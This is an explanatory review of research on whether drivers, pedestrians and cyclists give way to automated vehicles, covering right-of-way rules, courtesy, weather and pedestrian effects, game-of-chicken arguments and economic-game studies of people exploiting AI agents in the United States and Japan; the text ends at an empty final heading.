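# Do people give way to automated vehicles? Right of way, courtesy and signalling in mixed traffic

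## What does giving way mean, and how is it measured?

Giving way, or yielding, means slowing, stopping or waiting so that another road user can go first. Traffic depends on it wherever two paths cross. Sometimes the law requires it, and sometimes people do it out of courtesy. Road users now include automated vehicles (AVs), which do all the driving themselves in at least some conditions, with or without a person on board. Three questions are easily confused: whether people give way to other people, whether they give way to AVs, and how AVs should give way to people. Evidence on one often has little bearing on the others.

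A driver is on a two-way street with a lorry parked at one kerb and a van at the other, leaving room for only one vehicle between them. An AV with nobody on board is coming the other way and will reach the gap at about the same moment. Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) begin *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* with almost this scene and ask who will take priority, and why. In Britain, the Highway Code, the official guide to road rules, tells drivers to give way to oncoming vehicles before passing an obstruction on their own side (*Using the road (159 to 203)*). Under that rule, the driver should wait if the lorry is on their side and nothing blocks the AV's side, but with the van there as well, both vehicles should wait.

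### Law, courtesy and habit

Right of way is the legal priority to go first where two road users' paths cross. Road rules mostly express it as the other road user's duty to wait. According to the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, its rules never give anyone the right of way, but only advise when to give way to others. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty, a driver who has to give way must not carry on if that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. By that definition, a driver can pull out ahead of a distant car and still give way, if the other driver need only ease off.

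Courtesy yielding is giving way when the law does not require it. It takes two forms. A driver who has priority may give it up, as in the politeness Sikkenk and Terken asked about in their survey of polite driving. Or somebody may wait when nobody has priority, as one of the two must between the lorry and the van. A single stop can also begin as courtesy and become a legal duty. At a British zebra crossing, drivers "should" give way to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, but the law requires it ("must") only once the pedestrian has moved onto the crossing.

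Drivers also follow informal rules, which are habits so common at a certain kind of place that others count on them, whether or not the law agrees. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, social scientists at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, filmed one such habit and described it in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). At an American four-way stop, cars should cross in the order in which they arrive. But when one car sets off and blocks the car whose turn is next, a third car that arrived later but has a clear path often crosses at the same time. They called this "piggybacking". It breaks the rule, but it hardly affects the blocked driver, and other drivers accept it. Nissan's engineers took to the idea readily because their software already kept track of the queue. Even the formal rule requires some judgement, because cars stop, or keep rolling, at different distances from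 the line, and it is not obvious which of them has "arrived".

Problems arise when one person follows the rule and the other follows the habit. Even a driver who knows both has to guess which one the other person is following.

### Where the rules run out

At some places, the formal rules don't determine who goes first. One example is an unmarked T-junction in Germany, where traffic from the right goes first and a driver turning left waits for oncoming traffic. If three cars arrive together, each may have to wait for another. The car from the left is going straight on and must wait for the car coming up the stem of the T, which is on its right. The car on the stem must wait for the car from the right. The car from the right is turning left across the path of the car from the left, so it must wait for that car. Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations* (2026),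 put this situation to 140 participants in an online video survey. They cite an earlier five-hour observation of one junction, in which such deadlocks occurred in 9% of the interactions between vehicles.

When Strelau and Deml asked 33 of their participants who had the right of way, hardly anyone recognised the deadlock, and 94% of the answers were wrong. The most common mistake was to give priority to another car coming from the right, ignoring the rule about left turns. Participants who mistakenly thought they had priority rated themselves very likely to go first. Those who thought the car with priority over them would stop put their own chance of going first at 33%, against 18% for those who thought it would drive on. So people act on what they think the rule is and what they expect other drivers to do. An AV that knows the law perfectly and stops may leave all three cars standing, even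 though stopping looks like the safe choice.

The same gap in the rules exists at a narrow passage, with one vehicle fewer. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* (2022), an analysis of 100 filmed encounters at a two-sided bottleneck in Braunschweig, found no informal rule tying the order of passing to the order of arrival. The drivers settled who went first by how they moved. The first visible change was most often one driver braking, and that driver usually went second. Drivers who went first accelerated more often and for longer, and edged towards the middle of the road, while those who went second braked, stopped or pulled to the side.

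Road users need to negotiate at both merges and unsignalled crossings, for slightly different reasons. The Highway Code recommends merging in turn only at very low speeds, such as when approaching roadworks. At higher speeds a joining driver needs a gap, and another driver may have to make one. At a crossing without lights, the law may give priority to the pedestrian or the driver, but neither can be sure that the other has noticed them or intends to comply.

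### Cues, signals and the empty seat

Road users negotiate through implicit cues and explicit signals. An implicit cue is information that a vehicle's movement conveys, such as early braking or creeping forward. An explicit signal is a message that someone sends on purpose, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) offer a stricter test, under which a behaviour is implicit if it also serves the person performing it in some way other than communicating. Braking is implicit because it slows the car as well as showing an intention to yield, while a wave is purely explicit because it only communicates. A driver's glance is also implicit on this test, because the driver looks in order to see, even though the pedestrian learns from it too.

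An AV with nobody at the wheel cannot wave or glance at other road users, and Markkula and colleagues point out that its sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect. Many designers therefore propose putting lights, text or symbols on the outside of the vehicle. Research papers call this kind of display an external human-machine interface (eHMI). In a 2023 simulator experiment, reported in *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?*, Li, Lee and colleagues used a cyan band of light at the foot of the windscreen that lit up as the AV began braking to let the human driver through.

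The lack of a driver's wave probably matters less than most people would guess. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Nobody sounded a horn, two drivers flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. About half of the pedestrians they questioned in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Most of the streets had a 50 km/h limit, and Lee and colleagues expected more waving at lower speeds and in deadlocks. But explicit signals also played only a minor part at the Braunschweig bottleneck.

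People seem to wave when movement alone hasn't settled who goes first. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin recorded a woman at a four-way stop who held her partner back and waved a driver on. The driver waved the couple on instead, and they crossed. Under the Highway Code, drivers should not wave pedestrians across a zebra crossing, since another vehicle may be approaching, and should flash their headlights only to show that they are there.

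An empty driver's seat changes two other things. The first is the vehicle's reputation. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin reported in 2016 that the public already expected AVs to drive conservatively and worried that they would hold up traffic. Someone who is sure that the other vehicle will stop has less reason to stop first, which turns the narrow passage into what game theorists call a game of chicken. The second is social feedback. Markkula and colleagues treat as a separate class the behaviour that shows what one road user thinks of another's conduct, from a raised hand of thanks to a rude gesture. An empty AV has nobody inside to thank a driver who gives way or glare at one who barges past. Whether people treat AVs worse for these reasons is an empirical question.

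### What researchers measure

The simplest measure is stated willingness. Researchers describe or show an encounter and ask people what they would do. Strelau and Deml, for example, asked participants how likely they were to drive first, on a scale from 0 to 100%. People may not do what they say they would, and the surrounding questions can shift their answers. Participants who also had to predict what the other cars would do gave higher likelihoods of driving first than everyone else, although all of them had watched the same videos.

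The share of people who yield is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of the question, but it depends on what counts as yielding. At a zebra crossing in Munich, Lee and colleagues saw 74% of vehicles slow down for pedestrians and 56% stop, so the yielding rate is 74% if slowing down is enough and 56% if a vehicle must stop. The measure depends just as much on which encounters are included. Markkula and colleagues define an interaction as a situation in which at least two road users appear to adapt to the chance that both want the same space at the same time. If a pedestrian waits while a car drives past and its driver doesn't react, that normally isn't an interaction by this definition, so a study that counted only interactions would leave out the plainest case of not giving way.

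The accepted gap is the distance or time to an approaching vehicle at which someone chooses to cross or pull in ahead of it. Time is usually more informative than distance, because a car 40 metres away arrives in 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h but in 4.8 seconds at 30 km/h. If people accept shorter gaps in front of AVs than in front of other cars, they are leaving more of the yielding to the AV. The reason can't be inferred from the gap alone, since a pedestrian who trusts the AV's brakes and one who doesn't care about holding it up may step out at the same instant.

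Two further measures come from car-following and are only indirect measures of courtesy. Following distance is the space a driver leaves to the vehicle ahead; the Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. A longer distance leaves room for others to merge, but the driver may be keeping it only out of wariness of the vehicle in front. Braking reaction time is how long a driver takes to respond when another vehicle brakes or cuts in. It depends on alertness and on what the driver expected, so a slow reaction is poor evidence of rudeness.

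### How researchers study it

Written and video scenarios are cheap and give every participant the same encounter. Their main weakness is that participants risk nothing and no other road user reacts to them. Strelau and Deml's videos went black one second before the three cars stopped, so participants never waited through the standoff or saw another driver become impatient.

Driving simulators and virtual reality let participants act, and let researchers keep the other vehicle's movements the same while changing what participants believe about it. Li and colleagues seated each of 40 drivers at one simulator and an experimenter at another, behind a curtain. Before each trial, a message told the driver that the other car was either an AV or driven by a human. Software controlled that car in every trial, but in the "human" trials the experimenter worked the pedals to make noise. The drawback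 of simulation is that a collision hurts no one, and a screen may hide small movements. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, which reviews 15 studies from 2024 and 2025, describes a simulator experiment by Mohammad and colleagues (2024). In that experiment, short dabs of braking meant to signal intention had no effect on drivers, perhaps because the drivers could not perceive them.

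In a hidden-driver study, also called a Wizard of Oz study, a human secretly drives a car that appears to drive itself, often on a real street. Road users may not notice that the car seems to be automated. Only 18.7% of those in a German study by Harkin and colleagues (2025) correctly identified it as an AV. In a Dutch study by Berge and colleagues (2025), 30% of cyclists noticed that there was no visible driver, and 98% did once the experimenters prompted them. People who have not noticed anything unusual cannot be reacting to automation, so a finding of "no difference" in such a study is weaker evidence than it appears. But telling people that the car is an AV may itself affect the results. Mohammad and colleagues observed that people tend to treat the AV differently in studies that announce it, while there is often no difference in studies that do not. Li and colleagues, however, announced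 the label before every trial, and it made no difference to how safe or trustworthy drivers rated the approaching vehicle.

Recordings of real traffic avoid the pretence, but researchers have less control over the conditions. Observers also have to infer intentions from movements, which isn't always possible. Lee and colleagues dropped "clearly made eye contact" from their checklist after a pilot because nobody could establish it with certainty. In recordings of real AVs, an AV may differ from the cars around it in driving style (how it habitually drives) as well as in having no driver. If people behave differently towards it, either could be the cause. Recordings of real AVs are also scarcer than the volume of research suggests. Four of the 15 studies that Lee and Domeyer review used natural traffic data, and all four concerned interactions between people. The ten on AVs relied on simulators,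 headsets, pictures and hidden drivers.

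## When do drivers give up their right of way out of courtesy?

In *Rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles*, Sikkenk and Terken (2015) showed 58 people traffic scenarios and asked whether they would give right of way. Whether participants said they would depended on the weather, how vulnerable the other road user was and their own driving style. Sikkenk and Terken wanted to know whether people should be able to influence how polite their AV is. But they measured people's own courtesy, so their results don't show whether drivers treat an AV differently from a car with a human driver.

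Each of these factors could make drivers more or less courteous. Rain, for example, might make a driver feel sorry for a pedestrian or reluctant to brake. *SPAT* (Şahin Ippoliti, Colley and colleagues, 2025) summarises two psychological explanations of helping that lead to different predictions. According to the empathy-altruism hypothesis, people help because they feel for someone in need, so pedestrians who are frail or soaked by rain should receive the most courtesy. According to the arousal: cost–reward model, seeing someone in difficulty makes people uncomfortable, and they weigh the drawbacks of helping against the consequences of not helping. A driver's hurry may then matter as much as the pedestrian's need. The evidence from the road fits the second explanation better, although the researchers who gathered it were mostly not testing either.

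Most of the field evidence comes from crossings where drivers are supposed to stop anyway, so it mixes courtesy with obedience. In practice, drivers treat these rules as leaving them a good deal of discretion. *Exploratory Analysis of Driver Yielding at Low-Speed, Uncontrolled Crosswalks in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Schneider et al., 2018) reports that at 20 junctions observed in autumn 2016, drivers yielded 60 of the 364 times a pedestrian wanted to cross (16%). Since 2022, the Highway Code has advised British drivers to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into or out of. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (Poulter, 2026) cites an observational study in London in which 31% of drivers turning off a main road did so. A driver who stops where most don't may be more courteous than other drivers, or may just know the rule better.

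### Rain, snow and fog

The clearest sign that bad weather makes drivers more considerate comes from Winnipeg. In *Pedestrian Safety at Crosswalks* (Lacoste, Campbell and colleagues, 2014), a team member repeatedly crossed the same street on three winter days, at a crossing with signs but no flashing lights. The first approaching driver stopped or slowed enough to let them cross in 62% of 102 crossings in heavy snow, 56% of 100 in light snow and 50% of 106 on a clear day.

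The difference between heavy snow and clear weather may not reflect sympathy for someone standing in a blizzard. With about 100 crossings a day, it could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 25 percentage points). Lacoste and colleagues also noticed that traffic was slower when it snowed. The snowbanks beside the road grew all winter, and by the clear day, in March, they were at least two metres high and may have hidden the pedestrian from drivers. However, the drop from heavy snow to clear weather was about as large for a pedestrian waiting on the central island (from 81% to 69%) as for one at the kerb (from 51% to 41%), which is weak evidence that kerbside snowbanks don't explain the whole difference.

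Slower traffic could easily explain the apparent increase in yielding in snow. Lacoste and colleagues cite a study of crossings on two-lane roads in which 63–75% of drivers yielded where traffic moved at up to about 32 km/h, 42–52% at 48 km/h and only 17–19% at 64 km/h. Given these differences, a modest reduction in speed would raise yielding by as much as the snow appeared to.

Slippery roads should have the opposite effect, because a driver who can't stop in time can't yield, even if they want to. A car's braking distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the friction between the tyres and the road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h with a friction of 0.35, the values Lacoste and colleagues used for this street, the braking distance is 28 metres. They put the total stopping distance, including the distance covered while the driver reacts, at 63 metres.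 If ice halves the friction, the braking distance doubles to 56 metres. But braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing to 35 km/h brings it back to 28 metres, and the car also covers less ground while the driver reacts. A driver who slows down enough in snow can therefore stop for a pedestrian more easily than on a clear day, without being any more sympathetic.

Poor visibility seems to make drivers a little less willing to wait. Youssef, Plant and Waterson (2023), in *Narrow Passage Interactions*, asked 243 British drivers how likely they were to give way to an oncoming car where there was room for only one to pass. Participants said they were slightly less likely to give way in fog or at night than on a clear day. The oncoming driver is sheltered in a car, so sympathy for someone out in the weather can't play a part. Youssef and colleagues suggest that drivers may prefer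 to go first when it's hard to see, because that resolves the uncertainty sooner.

Observations of ordinary traffic show less. *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* (Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, 2025) found few earlier studies of whether weather or time of day affects yielding to pedestrians, and most of those reported no significant effect. In two of the studies it reviews, pedestrians crossed against the lights less often in rain or snow. If pedestrians are more cautious about crossing in bad weather, drivers have less reason to stop, which could hide any extra courtesy.

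To isolate the effect of sympathy, researchers would have to keep the road and traffic the same and change only how uncomfortable the pedestrian looks, for example by giving them an umbrella on only some crossings. The Winnipeg team compared different days, so road and traffic conditions could also have differed. For now, it's reasonable to think that weather affects yielding mainly through speed, braking and visibility, and that sympathy adds an unknown amount.

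### Older people, disabled people and groups

Drivers in Austin, Texas, yielded less often to older pedestrians, the opposite of what we would expect if they yielded out of sympathy. Haddad and colleagues collected over 1,000 hours of video at two junctions and recorded 3,124 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in which the law required the driver to yield. Both junctions had slip lanes, which let turning traffic bypass the lights, so drivers had to decide for themselves whether to stop.

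This is a large study, but it covers two junctions in one city, and earlier results differ. Most of the observational studies that Haddad and colleagues review found no effect of age, and one from Thailand found that drivers yielded more to older pedestrians. The Austin result may be because older people take longer to cross, so drivers who stop for them wait longer. Older people may also stand further from the edge of the road, which would let a driver pass without feeling rude.

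The closest thing to a test of pure courtesy is a study in England by Anciaes and colleagues (2020), part of the same review. They filmed three zebra crossings and 17 courtesy crossings, where the design of the street encourages drivers to stop but the law doesn't require it. Drivers didn't yield significantly more or less often to people using a wheelchair or a walking stick than to other pedestrians. Presumably only a small share of the 937 observations involved a visible disability, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that drivers reliably make way for anyone who looks vulnerable.

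Where drivers use their discretion, the pedestrian's gender and race have a more consistent effect, although they have little to do with need. Most studies in the review found that drivers yield more to women than to men. In staged experiments in Oregon and Nevada, drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians than to white pedestrians, and Black pedestrians waited longer at crossings. The Austin drivers also yielded less often to men and to Black or Brown pedestrians.

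Drivers generally yield more often to groups of pedestrians than to people on their own. Malenje, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, used a drone to film 13 crossings where pedestrians have the right of way. In their statistical model, each additional person waiting roughly doubled the odds that a driver would yield (the chance of yielding divided by the chance of not yielding). The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because the same model multiplies the odds by about 149,000 where there are police cameras, which suggests that its fit to the data is unstable. In a simpler model in the same paper, each extra pedestrian adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of yielding, and cameras add about 23.

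Two of the studies in Haddad and colleagues' review also found that drivers yield more to groups, and two, including the one in Milwaukee, found no significant effect. Where drivers do yield more to groups, they may do so for reasons other than sympathy, since a person in a group is no more fragile than a person alone. A group is easier to see, and Malenje and colleagues suggest that drivers may also take a crowd at the kerb as a sign that people have waited too long. Stopping for a group also helps more people and takes little more time than stopping for one person.

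Pedestrians' behaviour also matters. Every study in the review that looked at assertiveness, such as walking briskly up to the crossing or gesturing to the driver, found that it made drivers more likely to yield. Drivers were less likely to yield to pedestrians who broke the rules, and in Austin, crossing where or when they shouldn't was the strongest predictor of a driver failing to yield. Drivers seem more willing to stop for someone who clearly intends to cross and has the right to do so than for someone who looks helpless.

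These effects are all small compared with the effect of the street itself. In Milwaukee, the yielding rate at individual junctions ranged from 0% to 60%. In Winnipeg, Lacoste and colleagues compared two kinds of crossing on each of four streets. Drivers yielded immediately 42–65% of the time at crossings with only roadside signs, and 83–96% of the time at crossings where pedestrians could switch on overhead flashing lights. So when a study compares how drivers treat different people at different places, an effect of the street can look like an effect of the person.

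### The driver's hurry, mood and habits

The narrow-passage survey shows how much a driver's own circumstances matter. In Youssef and colleagues' base case, the participant is in a good mood, out for a leisurely drive on a clear day, and approaches a narrowing at 25 mph while a family car approaches from the other side at the same speed. The road narrows on both sides, so waiting is a courtesy. Participants rated how likely they were to give way from 1 ("definitely not") to 6 ("definitely"), and the median answer was 5 ("very likely"). They then answered again with one detail changed at a time. By convention, an effect size of 0.1 in the table is small and 0.5 is large.

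| What changed | Median answer (base case: 5) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| The participant is in a rush | 3 | 0.53 |
| The participant is driving uphill | 3 | 0.53 |
| There are cars behind the participant | 4 | 0.48 |
| The participant is in a bad mood | 4 | 0.46 |
| The other vehicle is an AV | 4 | 0.42 |
| There are cars behind the other driver | 4 | 0.40 |
| The other driver is older | 4 | 0.32 |
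| It is night | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| It is foggy | 5 | 0.18 |
| The other driver is a learner | 5 | 0.15 |

Being in a rush moved the median answer from "very likely" to "unlikely". Driving uphill did the same, perhaps because the Highway Code tells drivers to give way to vehicles coming uphill on country roads. Participants going uphill may therefore have been applying this rule rather than being less polite. Participants were less willing to wait for an older driver than in the base case, which fits the finding in Austin better than the idea of courtesy towards the vulnerable.

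Drivers were less likely to give way out of courtesy at the narrowing when cars were queuing behind them or behind the oncoming driver. Youssef and colleagues suggest that drivers with cars behind them feel pressure to keep moving. Other researchers have found the same at junctions, where drivers pull out into smaller gaps when a queue forms behind them. When the queue is behind the oncoming driver, letting one car through may mean waiting for all of them. This may explain why drivers are less likely to give way to a queue of cars but often more likely to give way to a group of pedestrians, who can cross side by side.

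Participants also ranked types of vehicle by how likely they were to let each one through first. They ranked learners' cars, buses and lorries highest, and sports cars, SUVs, taxis and AVs lowest. Drivers may be making allowances for learners. Youssef and colleagues point out that large vehicles have trouble finding somewhere to pull in, and that a collision with one would be worse. Drivers may therefore let a lorry go first out of consideration or to protect themselves. The researchers suspect that participants ranked AVs low because they expected AVs to drive cautiously and give way themselves. Participants answered between December 2020 and February 2021, when few of them could have met an AV at a narrow passage, so their answers reflect how they imagined one would behave.

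Youssef and colleagues measured driving style with the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire about how often people do or think various things while driving. In the base case, participants who described their own driving as careful were more willing to give way (a correlation of 0.36 among 160 people), and those who described it as risk-taking were less willing (−0.34). Angry and fast driving styles had weaker correlations, of about −0.2. These results support Sikkenk and Terken's finding that a driver's own style matters, and they show which styles go with more willingness to give way. But a correlation of 0.36 means that careful driving accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how participants ranked on willingness to give way.

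When participants imagined being in a rush, the link between careful driving and willingness to give way fell to 0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero, while the links with angry and fast driving strengthened to about −0.36. Careful drivers seem to be more courteous only when they have time. More anxious drivers were less willing to give way when there were cars behind them, perhaps because holding up a queue makes them nervous. Women were more willing than men to give way in the base case, and older drivers were more willing than younger ones when in a rush. A professional driving licence made no difference.

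There are good reasons to doubt the exact sizes of these effects. People who like to think of themselves as careful drivers will probably say that they let others through, whatever they do on the road. Asking the same question again with one detail changed may also have exaggerated the effect of circumstances, because it invites people to change their answer. Youssef and colleagues recruited partly through driving forums, and 72% of their participants were men. They argue that the comparisons between situations are more trustworthy than the absolute answers, and that seems right. The claim that a rush matters more than fog is better supported than the claim that a typical British driver is "very likely" to wait.

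Some observations of real driving agree with the survey. Lacoste and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers travelling in a line of traffic yielded less to pedestrians, as participants said they would with cars behind them. In one of the studies that Haddad and colleagues review, drivers were more likely to yield if they had just seen the driver ahead or in the next lane do so. Findings on how the driver's own vehicle affects yielding are inconsistent. Some studies found that drivers of SUVs, pickups and heavy vehicles yielded less to pedestrians, but in Austin, drivers of private vehicles yielded less than drivers of commercial ones. In Nevada, the yielding rate fell by about 3% for every extra $1,000 of the car's value, whereas a 2023 study by Greitemeyer found no significant link between yielding and the vehicle's status.

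Drivers who wait at a narrow passage may sometimes be following an informal rule about whose turn it is rather than being courteous. Several British participants volunteered that whoever is closer to the narrowing goes first. Youssef and colleagues cite a German observational study from 2020 that found the same habit, although the researchers who filmed the Braunschweig bottleneck found no such rule.

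### How people judge whether a driver is being courteous

Courtesy works only if the other person recognises it. Youssef and colleagues asked participants what would tell them that an oncoming driver was giving way. The most common answer was flashing headlights (93%), although the Highway Code advises against using them that way. Pulling in (84%), stopping (81%) and a hand gesture (74%) came next. Only 48% chose slowing down without stopping, and some read it as a sign that the driver was not giving way, so a driver who slows early to be polite may leave the other person unsure.

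Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues developed the Situational Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior in Traffic Scale (SPAT) to measure how courteous or aggressive another road user seems in a particular encounter. Most other questionnaires about politeness in traffic ask people to describe their own general habits. SPAT consists of 12 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "courteous" and "impolite", each rated on a seven-point scale. Because the pairs don't mention driving, people can use them to judge a pedestrian, a cyclist or an AV.

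To choose the pairs, Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues showed 318 people in the United States four illustrated scenes. In two of them the participant was a pedestrian, and a driver either let them cross or took their right of way at a crossing. In the other two the participant was the driver, and a pedestrian either let them go first or tried to annoy them. Participants rated each scene on 32 pairs. The researchers then used half of the answers to find which pairs people tended to answer alike, and the other half to check the result. The 12 pairs that they kept fall into three groups:

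- **Socialness** (four pairs) is whether the road user seems cooperative, helpful, courteous and prosocial, meaning that they act for others' benefit.
- **Awareness** (six pairs) is whether they seem attentive and mindful of others, and whether they acknowledge them.
- **Predictability** (two pairs) is whether they do what people expect.

The driver who let the pedestrian cross scored 6.69 out of 7 for socialness and 6.46 for awareness, but only 3.66 for predictability, which is below the middle of the scale. The pedestrian who let the driver go first had almost the same scores. The low predictability scores make sense, because the rules don't lead others to expect someone to give up their right of way. Some participants said that a courteous driver who stops suddenly could cause an accident. Taking someone else's right of way scored even lower, with 2.05 for predictability and 1.26 for socialness.

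The three groups are less distinct than their names suggest. In the two courteous scenes, the correlation between socialness and awareness was 0.96 or higher, so people hardly distinguished between a driver who was being kind and one who had noticed them. They distinguished more between the two in the aggressive scenes, where the correlations were 0.63 and 0.73, but the three-part model fitted those answers poorly. The scale is therefore better at separating kindness from predictability than from attentiveness. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues warn that the scale needs further testing outside the United States and in other languages, since ideas of courtesy differ between cultures.

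A test-track study also used the scale, with 24 drivers who each met an apparent AV, driven by a hidden driver, nine times at a narrow passage. The car's average SPAT score was 4.86 with its external display off and 5.37 when the display showed that it was slowing down. Predictability ratings also rose. When the display showed that the car was speeding up to go first, drivers found it more predictable than with the display off, but not significantly more courteous overall. The hidden driver always matched the car's movement to the display, so the higher score for slowing down may have come from the braking as much as from the display.

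## Why might people give way less to a machine?

In a survey by Youssef and colleagues, British drivers said they would be less willing to wait for an AV at a narrow passage than for a family car. This might be because going first is safe if the AV is almost certain to stop, or because people don't feel they owe a machine any courtesy. Both could be true, but they would lead to different behaviour. Someone who goes first because it's safe is likely to wait if they doubt the AV's sensors or brakes, while someone who feels no obligation is likely to push ahead even at walking pace, where there is little danger either way.

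### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a road with room for only one. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If everyone knows that a driver always swerves, other drivers will go straight, and that driver will always lose.

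Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game of chicken to analyse who gives way at pedestrian crossings. He argues that on most streets today, pedestrians let cars go first even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision than the driver does and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. With an AV, he argues, they needn't worry about either, and they know it will follow the law, so they can safely walk out in front of it as long as it has room to brake. The article first appeared online in 2016, and he summarised it for planners that year in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*.

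Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that going first is worth 4 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and a collision costs 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the approaching vehicle doesn't stop, the expected value of going first is:

4(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 4 − 1,004*p*

Going first has a positive expected value only if *p*, the chance that the vehicle fails to stop, is below about 0.4%. If human drivers fail to stop 1% of the time, the expected value is about −6, so the pedestrian should wait. If AVs fail to stop 0.01% of the time, it is about +3.9, so an equally polite pedestrian should go.

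At these failure rates, people who value going first at more than about 10 would step out in front of both human drivers and AVs. People who value it at less than about 0.1 would wait for both. Everyone in between would wait for a human driver but not for an AV.

Millard-Ball notes that a good way to win a game of chicken is to act as if you would rather die than lose, which an AV can't do. A pedestrian may only have to step into the street to make an AV slow down, and a cyclist can ride in the middle of the lane. Millard-Ball concludes that AVs are likely to be slow in dense city centres. Planners could respond by fencing pedestrians in and penalising more jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

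Manufacturers also have a legal reason to make their vehicles stop. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, an article in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, reported that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for any collisions involving their vehicles. To keep that promise affordable, they would have to design AVs that avoid hitting even people who step out when they shouldn't.

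### What do people owe a machine?

Besides fearing a crash, drivers may give way because they would feel guilty about pushing in, hope that somebody will return the favour, or want to avoid an angry look. These motives are weaker with an empty AV, which has no feelings to hurt and can't look angry. If it gives way to everyone regardless, drivers also get nothing in return for being courteous to it.

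Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, separated this explanation from the chicken argument by asking people what they expected their partner to do. In one of their nine experiments, 204 people played a single round of chicken for money, either with another person or with an AI agent. If both cooperated, each got 70 points, worth two cents apiece. If only one cooperated, that player got 20 and the other 100. If neither did, both got nothing.

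Of the participants who faced a person, 69% cooperated, compared with 56% of those who faced the AI. Yet about as many expected the AI to cooperate (70%) as expected a person to (67%). The chicken argument can't explain this result, because it relies on people being surer that the machine will yield than that a person will.

Two of the other games help explain why participants cooperated less with the AI. In the stag hunt, a player who refuses to cooperate with a cooperative partner earns more than the partner, but less than they would by cooperating. Participants cooperated almost as often with the AI (80%) as with people (86%), so they took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more money, not simply to beat it. In a game that Karpus and colleagues designed to test reciprocity, the partner first took a risk to do the participant a favour. About 43% of participants repaid a person,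 but only 22% repaid the AI, and those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

Chicken is the game most like traffic, but its result is one of the less certain. Karpus and colleagues used a one-sided test, and the difference between 69% and 56% would just miss significance in a conventional two-sided test.

The gap also shrank when the researchers repeated the game with 214 people and described the AI differently. More of them cooperated with it than before. Karpus and colleagues put this down partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic. In repeats of the trust game, participants still readily exploited the AI.

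### Japan, the United States and China

People's sense of obligation to machines may depend on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each played one round of one of two games, with either a person or an AI agent.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. The table shows how many participants cooperated.

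| Game | Country | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game (second player) | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game (second player) | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

American participants cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with people in both games. Japanese participants did not, although there was a gap of 10 percentage points in the trust game. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed in Japan, so it can't show that Japanese people treat machines and people alike. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game.

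Guilt followed the same pattern. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had done the same rated theirs at 0.7, compared with 1.5 for Americans who had exploited a person. Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may keep Japanese people from exploiting AI agents, but they measured it after the game, so they can't tell whether it affected how people played.

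These findings are older than the publication date suggests. The American figures come from the 2021 paper, and the Japanese participants played between June and August 2021, before ChatGPT was released. People who now use AI every day may feel differently about it.

An earlier experiment found no such difference between the two countries. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 945 people in Japan and the United States play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told participants that they were playing with a person or a machine, but everyone played against the same script, which copied the participant's previous move. The partner had a virtual face typical of either the participant's own country or the other one, and its expression changed with the results.

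When the face was from the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed people and 34% with supposed machines. When it was from their own country, there was no significant gap. A familiar face may have made participants kinder to machines, but when the face showed no emotion, they also tended to cooperate less with people from their own country than with foreigners, which would narrow the gap too. The gap for foreign faces disappeared if the face looked happy after both players cooperated and regretful after exploiting the participant. External displays that appeal to drivers' sympathy are based on the same reasoning.

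The two studies may disagree because de Melo and Terada gave the machine a face and let people play repeatedly, while Karpus and colleagues did neither. The difference is also not simply between East and West. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat an AV in traffic than a human-driven car.

### Taking turns

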